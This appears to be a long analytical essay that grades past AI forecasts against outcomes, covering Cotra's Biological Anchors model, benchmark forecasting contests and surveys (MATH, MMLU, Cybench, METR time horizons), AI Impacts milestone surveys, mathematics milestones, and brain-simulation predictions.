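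In Anthropic's own account, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Crox estimates that OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022. If physical computation had grown 3.6-fold a year since then, a 2026 model would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, at least fifty times as much as these Claude models. Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the comparison does not show that training runs stopped growing everywhere.

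Some of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Estimates based only on pre-training leave out such gains.

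### One wrong number or an unsound method

Alexander argues that the model was nearly right except for its figure for algorithmic progress. In his view, correcting that figure alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Capabilities have broadly followed effective compute, as Cotra assumed. The strangest anchors matter little because the very high and very low ones roughly cancel, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized system that plans over hours or days barely changes the result.

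The growth rates only partly support him. For a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the short formula gives 2052 with Cotra's rates. Changing only the algorithm rate, from 1.3 to 3.0, moves the date to 2036. Correcting everything except the algorithm rate moves it to 2038. Both corrections together give about 2032.

Alexander also cites a recalculation by Crox that arrives at 2030. Crox was updating a later model by Tom Davidson, which adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The new growth rates moved that model's date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached about 2030 by also cutting the computation required to fully automate the economy from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He judged that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had assumed.

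Critics of the method distrust that requirement most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that the computation used by brains or by evolution reveals little about what an artificial system needs, so averaging several such guesses does not make them informative. He also expected researchers to find new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture. In April 2020, the economist David Roodman had already mainly criticized how Cotra combined her anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*).

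Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best candidate for such a new method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, about when these models appeared. Alexander accepts that progress sped up but thinks the change is too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. Either way, Yudkowsky's prediction of earlier dates looks good, though that doesn't show his reason for it was correct.

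The evidence so far does not show whether the anchors were sound. Even with Cotra's original growth rates, the formula gives 2030 if the gap was a little under four orders of magnitude instead of twelve. Overestimating the requirement and underestimating growth would both make the forecast date too late, and only growth can be measured before someone builds a transformative system.

The model also has a simpler fault that does not depend on the anchors. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed it two years after its release, pointed out that Cotra had entered chip prices and algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. Her main source on algorithms implied 1.7-fold growth per year. She adjusted that figure and expected many readers to disagree with the adjustment. A range that reflected those doubts would have given early dates more probability.

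## Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2026

The Biological Anchors model uses effective compute to estimate what AI systems can do. Benchmark scores measure this more directly, and forecasters have predicted them in contests and surveys since 2021. The table lists median forecasts that can now be compared with a final or partial outcome.

| Forecast | Quantity | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
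|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Hypermind, 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
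| AI Digest survey | Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | about 7% | 14% | 33% by December 2025 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
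| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 5 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours by November 2026 |

Only the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. The errors vary greatly in size, though, and respondents to the AI Digest survey were, as a group, close on most questions.

### MATH and MMLU

The two text benchmarks in the Hypermind contest, MMLU and MATH, are hard for people too. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. MATH consists of problems from high-school competitions, and computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researchers who built MATH found that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms as well as larger models.

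A forecast of 12.7% looked bold at the time. It was nearly double the existing score, and Steinhardt himself had expected less. On 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, Google published a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters' error was much more than bad luck with the closing date, because the Hypermind forecasters had expected a score of just over 50% in 2025, and Minerva reached about that level three years early.

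Steinhardt also checked whether he had hired bad forecasters. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The group didn't have Hypermind's limits on how wide a distribution could be, yet 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

The MMLU outcome also fell in the far tail of the Hypermind forecast, although the median forecast was only about 10 points too low. The video forecast was nearly right. Progress on the contest's fourth benchmark, which tests robustness to altered images, was a little slower than forecast.

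In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The outcomes, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. He had listed specific changes that might raise each score, such as larger models and better prompting, and estimated how much each would add. When he reviewed the list a year later, it included most of the right changes, but he had forgotten that developers would train the next models on more data. The research team that scored 69.6% on MATH had another method that added almost ten points, but it used training data that the contest rules did not allow. Counting that result would probably have put the outcome above his median.

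Hypermind's forecasters made a smaller error on MATH in 2023, and the outcome fell inside their range. They did badly again on MMLU. A month before forecasts closed, their median was 72.5%. Steinhardt publicly called this too low because combining two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the forecasters' distribution.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

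XPT participants forecast scores for 2024 and 2030, so they had to look further ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the 2024 outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Benchmark | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

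If these are the chances of a score at least as high as the one that occurred, subtracting them from 100 gives outcome percentiles, which average 70 for the experts and 88 for the superforecasters. On three independent questions, an unbiased forecaster would average 70 or more about 12% of the time and 88 or more less than 1% of the time. The experts' under-forecasting could easily be chance. The superforecasters' is less likely to be chance, but the same few language models produced the scores on all three tests, so the questions aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than a 1% probability would normally indicate.

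Some of the gap between superforecasters and experts came from how much they knew about recent results. In the first stage, around July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Minerva had just scored 50.3%, and many of them had apparently missed it. Experts were more likely to have heard, and their final median forecast for the 2024 score was 80%. One participant left the MMLU question unanswered because he had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did. Any participants who had such knowledge and did answer would make experts look better at forecasting than they were.

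### The AI Digest 2025 survey

This survey includes five benchmarks of technical work. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real Python projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

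The median respondent was within a point on FrontierMath, within 0.03 on RE-Bench, about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly 13 too low on OSWorld. The largest miss was 20 points, on Cybench. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Epoch AI reports that the share of ranges that did contain it was lowest on Cybench, at 70%, and highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. The average over the five benchmarks is 81%, so respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been.

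The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it. The pooled median of 40% was nearly perfect because it fell between the two. The later forecasters also had a misleading starting point, because the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose tests of o3 never gave more than 18.7%.

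The other outcomes are uncertain too. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested stronger models might have scored higher. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, and the benchmark's maintainers had changed most of its tasks in July 2025. None of this would make the survey as inaccurate as the 2021 MATH forecast, but describing it as "close on most" requires counting a 13-point miss as close.

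On Cybench, some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but didn't consider how quickly scores had been rising. Others thought companies would hide good results, since a high score might suggest that a model was dangerous. The survey's outdated starting score of 35% probably lowered forecasts too. The median forecast was equivalent to tripling the odds of success, which gives about 62% from a starting score of 35% and about 71% from the correct score of 45%. The outdated score may account for almost half of the 20-point error.

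Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

In LEAP's survey of November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledged that the median expert seemed to be "substantially underestimating" progress. It added that later scores could not undo the error, because the question counts the best result on any set of problems.

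However, a commenter noted that the relevant set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three. GPT-5.2 then solved five, a score of 33% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A few different problems could therefore have made the forecast for 2026 look much less wrong. It is harder to explain this way how the score reached the 2030 forecast within weeks.

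Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later scored his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He gives a higher figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, and had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. On FrontierMath, he had expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel had forecast lower FrontierMath scores than he did, so they underestimated progress by more.

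LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026. But the superforecasters in the comparison last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done since. The 2028 forecast could still prove about right, because it was for AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them.

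### Time horizons

A percentage score becomes useless once models approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, avoids some of this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a model can do. It pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take, then has an AI model attempt each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

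log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the time a task takes a person and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model has a 50% chance, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve reaches an 80% chance. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Neither figure is the time the AI spends working, which is usually much less.

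METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated that the best model's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes. This horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Later forecasters could extend this long trend, but the possible speedup was an early sign that doing so might produce forecasts that were too low.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest 80% time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April. This exceeded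 the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' median is almost exactly what the 1.5-hour record would grow to by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months would give about 7.5 hours.

In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written in March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the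 year, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra knew the February figure for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and she counted 19 software engineering tasks among them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those 19 at least once. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

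METR then added harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the record would be about 35 hours at the end of December and would not reach 100 hours until mid-2027. Cotra's January forecast, which she had abandoned as too low, now looks fairly good, and her March revision looks too high.

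The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between and did not count unreleased models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The top of this range is still well below 100 hours, but the bottom would mean that the January forecast was also too high.

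Good forecasts of these horizons may still be poor forecasts of useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike most real work. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's November tests that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

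### Why the forecasts missed

Todd blames part of his error on thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds, which led him to underestimate progress on benchmarks where scores started low. The table below compares the factor by which forecasters expected the odds of success to grow with the factor by which they actually grew. Each period is about a year.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast multiple | Actual multiple |
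|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, to 2022 | 6.9% | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| MMLU, to 2022 | 44% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, to 2023 | 67.5% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.7 |

MMLU is the only benchmark here with two successive gains, and they are fairly similar in log-odds, as a steady rise on that scale requires. Repeating the first gain in log-odds would have given a forecast of about 85% for 2023, very close to the actual 86.4%. Repeating it in percentage points would have given 91%. The Hypermind median was 72.5%, far below both extrapolations, so its forecasters expected progress to slow sharply.

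LEAP's experts did something similar on LiveCodeBench Pro. They expected the score to rise from about 7% to 14% in a year and to 33% by 2030. Gaining another 7 points every year would have taken it to 43%. Their main mistake was to expect each year's gain to be smaller than the last. Using the right scale would also have helped them, since repeating the first year's step in log-odds gives about 81% by 2030.

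Straight-line thinking explains even less of the MATH error. Scores had barely moved before Minerva, so extrapolating the past trend would not have predicted a 14-fold rise in the odds on any scale. Straight-line thinking can't explain the time horizon errors either, because a time horizon has no upper limit and forecasters routinely project it to keep doubling. Knowing about the curve can also mislead forecasters. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that SWE-bench Verified scores were on the steep part of their curve, and that was the benchmark they over-forecast.

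Forecasters' doubts about the recent trend better explain the errors of 2025 and 2026. Todd did not know whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's forecast for the 80% horizon followed the old trend almost exactly. An early 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, correctly measured the faster pace but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR reported the same rate in November, a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not come by then. Progress may even have accelerated again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

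This explanation cannot apply to the forecasts of 2021 and 2022, because they were made before the trend changed. It also has exceptions. People who forecast FrontierMath just after o3, and Cotra just after Opus 4.6, gave too much weight to a single impressive result, and their forecasts were too high or probably too high. Simple rules often do well. Across all 38 resolved XPT questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend.

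Companies may also raise scores faster than forecasters expect by training models for the tests or for very similar tasks. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted and where a program can check the answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and its setup had not been a focus of recent training. But it had only about a year of earlier data, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

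SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit this account. Companies put it near the top of their model announcements and employ people to improve their scores on it, yet the forecast was too high. The survey respondents knew about these efforts and overestimated their effect. Other forecasts were also too high. In August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the best score was 75%, while the scenario AI 2027 had predicted 85% by the end of that month. GPT-4's MMLU score in 2023 is also a counterexample, because OpenAI achieved it without training the model specially for the test and forecasts were still far too low. Targeted training can raise a score, but it causes an under-forecast only when forecasters don't expect it.

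Faulty questions should have the opposite effect, because a wrong answer key can stop even a perfect model from reaching 100%. But they do not quite explain the SWE-bench Verified result. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%, while the best single model scored 80.9%. The many models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so the best model was failing some that others could solve. Epoch AI could not fully explain the shortfall and thought it might be partly due to chance.

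Forecasters can also mistake the limits of current models for a limit in the test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. It allowed for errors in 10%, which left about 20% that were probably out of reach for models of the time. A forecast that treated 70% as a lasting ceiling would have been 24 points too low by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

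## Survey dates for AI milestones

Experts have also forecast when AI will reach particular milestones. The best-known forecasts come from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. As of 2023, the dates from her first survey looked about right overall. Since then, AI has reached some milestones in mathematics decades before researchers expected.

### How the surveys produce a median date

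*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the next two. For each survey, the team contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
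|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns give the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do everything better and more cheaply than human workers. More than 1,000 researchers took part in a fourth survey in December 2024, which AI Impacts published in 2026 as ESPAI 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the surveys are all very similar.

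The respondents know AI research well, but most had not thought hard about dates. In 2023, only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would match people at everything. The mix of respondents also affects the results. In 2016, those with undergraduate degrees from Asia put that date 30 years away, while those with degrees from North America put it 74 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early.

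Besides the two general questions, the 2016 survey covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, and each respondent made forecasts for four of them. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents gave the years by which a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

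Either way, a respondent supplies three points on a curve of probability against time. The team finds the gamma distribution (a flexible curve often used for waiting times) that passes closest to the three points, then averages the curves of all n respondents. The survey's median date is the time t at which

(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n = 0.5

where Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's fitted probability that the milestone arrives by time t. As Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out, both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

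The fitted date for a milestone can differ a lot from the typical answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the raw medians. For writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, the median 50% date among respondents who named years was seven years away, in 2023. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was a 25% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty. The fitted date in the paper is about 2026.

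### The 2016 milestones, graded in 2023

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, compared the 2016 survey dates with what AI could do by 2023. He used the raw medians from respondents who named years. He judged the dates "just right", with six milestones reached earlier than forecast and six later. Only one milestone fell outside the range between the respondents' 10% and 90% dates. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022, and it had not.

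His totals add up only if milestones reached within about a year of the forecast date count as on time. Five milestones meet that standard, including winning at poker (forecast for 2019 and reached that year) and writing a school essay. The remaining 15 had not been reached and were not yet due.

The split of six early and six late changes easily, though. Two of the early arrivals are transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video. Alexander marks both as reached in his table for the 2016 survey but as not reached in his tables for the later one. Without them, the count is four early and six late. Using the paper's fitted dates instead of the raw medians gives at least seven early and four late, because the essay becomes an early arrival, and translation and telephone banking, which Alexander counts as late, are no longer due by 2023.

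Some grades also depend on how strictly the grader reads the milestone. Alexander's judges accepted the poker milestone because an AI called Pluribus had beaten champions at Texas hold 'em, although the wording was "win the World Series of Poker". They did not accept the translation milestone, which required the AI to match an untrained bilingual person for most types of text and most popular languages. A task counts as feasible even if no lab attempts it, so a grader who waits for a demonstration may date the milestone too late.

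### The early-resolution effect

Counting early and late arrivals has a deeper problem that more careful judging would not fix. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, with the probability spread evenly over twenty years. If they are exactly right, five milestones arrive every year.

| Years since the forecast | Reached | Reached by the 50% date | Reached after it |
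|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 15 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A fair test after five years adds up the probabilities for all the milestones, including those not yet reached. Each of the 100 milestones had a 25% chance of arriving by then, so the forecasters expected 25 arrivals, and 25 occurred. Grading only the reached milestones would wrongly suggest that the forecasters expected too little progress, because all 25 arrived early. After fifteen years, two thirds of the reached milestones would still count as early, and this bias disappears only when every milestone has arrived.

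This effect shaped Alexander's tally, in which all six early arrivals had a forecast date of 2026. Among the 11 milestones due by 2023, five arrived within a year of their date and six were late, which suggests over-forecasting. But this group is biased too, because the tasks with the earliest forecast dates tend to include those that respondents wrongly thought were easy.

Adding up probabilities avoids both problems. The table below shows, for each kind of task, the sum of the estimated chances that each milestone would be feasible by mid-2023. Each estimate comes from drawing straight lines between the median 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The last column gives two numbers where Alexander's tables disagree.

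| Kind of task | Milestones | Expected by mid-2023 | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and code | 13 | 4.3 | 6 or 7 |
| Games | 7 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Images, music and other | 7 | 3.0 | 2 or 3 |
| All | 32 | 12.6 | 9 or 11 |

Respondents who gave probabilities were more cautious than those who gave years. Their median answers imply that about 13 milestones would be reached within ten years, or roughly nine within seven if the probability accumulates evenly over time. The actual number is between the two groups' expectations or at one end of that range, so Alexander's overall verdict holds up.

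Forecasts tended to expect too little progress in language and too much in games and physical tasks. This is weak evidence, because the groups are small and someone who already knows the outcomes can choose groups that fit the pattern. The physical group has only three tasks: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set and outrunning the fastest people over 5 kilometres on two legs. Alexander found that none had been achieved, but the forecast date had passed only for laundry. Games fell further short of the forecasts. Labs may have stopped working on some of them, although Angry Birds has its own AI competition.

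The forecast for folding laundry could still become a clearer miss. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by 2021 or 2022, and a 90% chance by 2026. If no robot can do this by the end of 2026, they will have been wrong about something they thought nearly certain.

Eleven more of the median dates from the 2016 survey fell between 2024 and 2026, so the 2023 grading is now out of date. A new grading would have to choose between two sets of answers, because the survey team randomly assigned respondents either to name years or to give probabilities. Those who named years expected AI to reach more than 18 of the 32 milestones by mid-2026, while those who gave probabilities expected about 13. If AI had reached 16, the first group would have over-forecast and the second would have under-forecast.

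### How the dates moved

Alexander judged the 2022 survey much more harshly. According to his 2023 grading, AI had already reached nine of the milestones, all before the new median dates. None of those dates was earlier than 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to be early, and the direction of the error is uninformative. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon.

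Three of the nine milestones had been met before the survey began. Respondents expected AI to win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as harder than it was. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that the median forecasts had put four to ten years away.

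One explanation is that people answer with a number of years that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current year. Respondents put laundry 5.5 years away in 2016 and 5 years away in 2022. Across all 32 milestones, the median date slipped by three years in the six years between surveys, which Alexander places halfway between a fixed date and one that always stays the same distance away. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because their habitual answers happened to fit the progress of the following seven years. However, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 524 researchers in a separate 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had.

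The forecast dates changed direction after ChatGPT's release. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for machines being able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 32 narrower milestones moved much less, with 21 becoming earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year.

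The 13-year shift is small compared with the effects of wording. In 2023, respondents who named a year gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, while the probabilities given by the other half implied 34 years. The 50% date for all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Respondents who dated all occupations had first considered four specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made full automation seem harder. Someone grading these forecasts later could therefore find the same researchers far too cautious or roughly right, depending on the question.

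### Olympiad gold and unsolved problems

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, the median respondent who named a year expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. The median year for routinely proving new theorems good enough for top journals was 2066. By 2022, these dates had moved up to 2027 and 2037, while the dates for most other milestones had moved later.

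The XPT forecasters also underestimated progress in contest mathematics. AI systems reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had considered the 2024 benchmark results much more likely.

Experts expected AI to take even longer to solve problems that nobody had solved. In 2023, Grace's team added a milestone in which AI receives a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one "without more input from humans". The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. According to Todd, the median date in ESPAI 2024 was about 2054. OpenAI's system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than two years after the forecast and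 about 28 years before the median date.

Other forecasters were closer but still too cautious. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. The event in 2026 doesn't contradict the median forecast, but it came 14 years before the deadline. The LEAP question was also easier to satisfy, because it allowed for substantial human work. Todd had put only a 7% chance on a solution by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

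The early-resolution effect applies to these cases too, since graders can score them now only because the milestones came early. A late median is also compatible with a fair chance of early success. In 2016, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance within nine. Some milestones with a median date of 2054 should therefore arrive by 2026 even if the forecasters are unbiased.

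But the effect probably doesn't explain the whole record in mathematics. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result about a 1 in 43 chance, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These successes share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than independent surprises would be, but they do show that forecasters misjudged something common to all of mathematics. Todd had expected models to take much longer to progress from hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, to problems that need new ideas.

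A strict grader could still count one of the 2016 milestones as unmet. It requires an AI to come up with publishable theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". Solving a famous problem someone else posed does not show that an AI can choose a good problem. Respondents who gave probabilities in 2016 put the chance of reaching this milestone by 2026 at 5%.

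## Brain simulation and the understanding of the brain

AI solved hard mathematical problems decades before experts expected, but forecasts about the brain have mostly named dates that were too early. Since the late 1990s, several well-known researchers have named a year by which someone would simulate a brain or explain an important part of how it works. None of the forecasts below whose date has passed came true on time.

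| Forecaster | What they expected | By | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christof Koch, 1998 | A "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness | 2023 | No agreed pattern |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Technology to scan an entire human brain in detail | 2020–2025 | Detailed scans of about 1 mm³ |
| Henry Markram, 2009 | A working artificial human brain | 2019 | Models of small parts of rodent brains |
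| David Dalrymple, 2011 | A simulated worm (*C. elegans*) | 2020 | Partial models |
| Henry Markram, about 2013 | A human brain simulated cell by cell | about 2023 | Maps and models of separate regions |
| Ray Kurzweil, repeatedly | A reverse-engineered human brain | 2029 | Not yet due |

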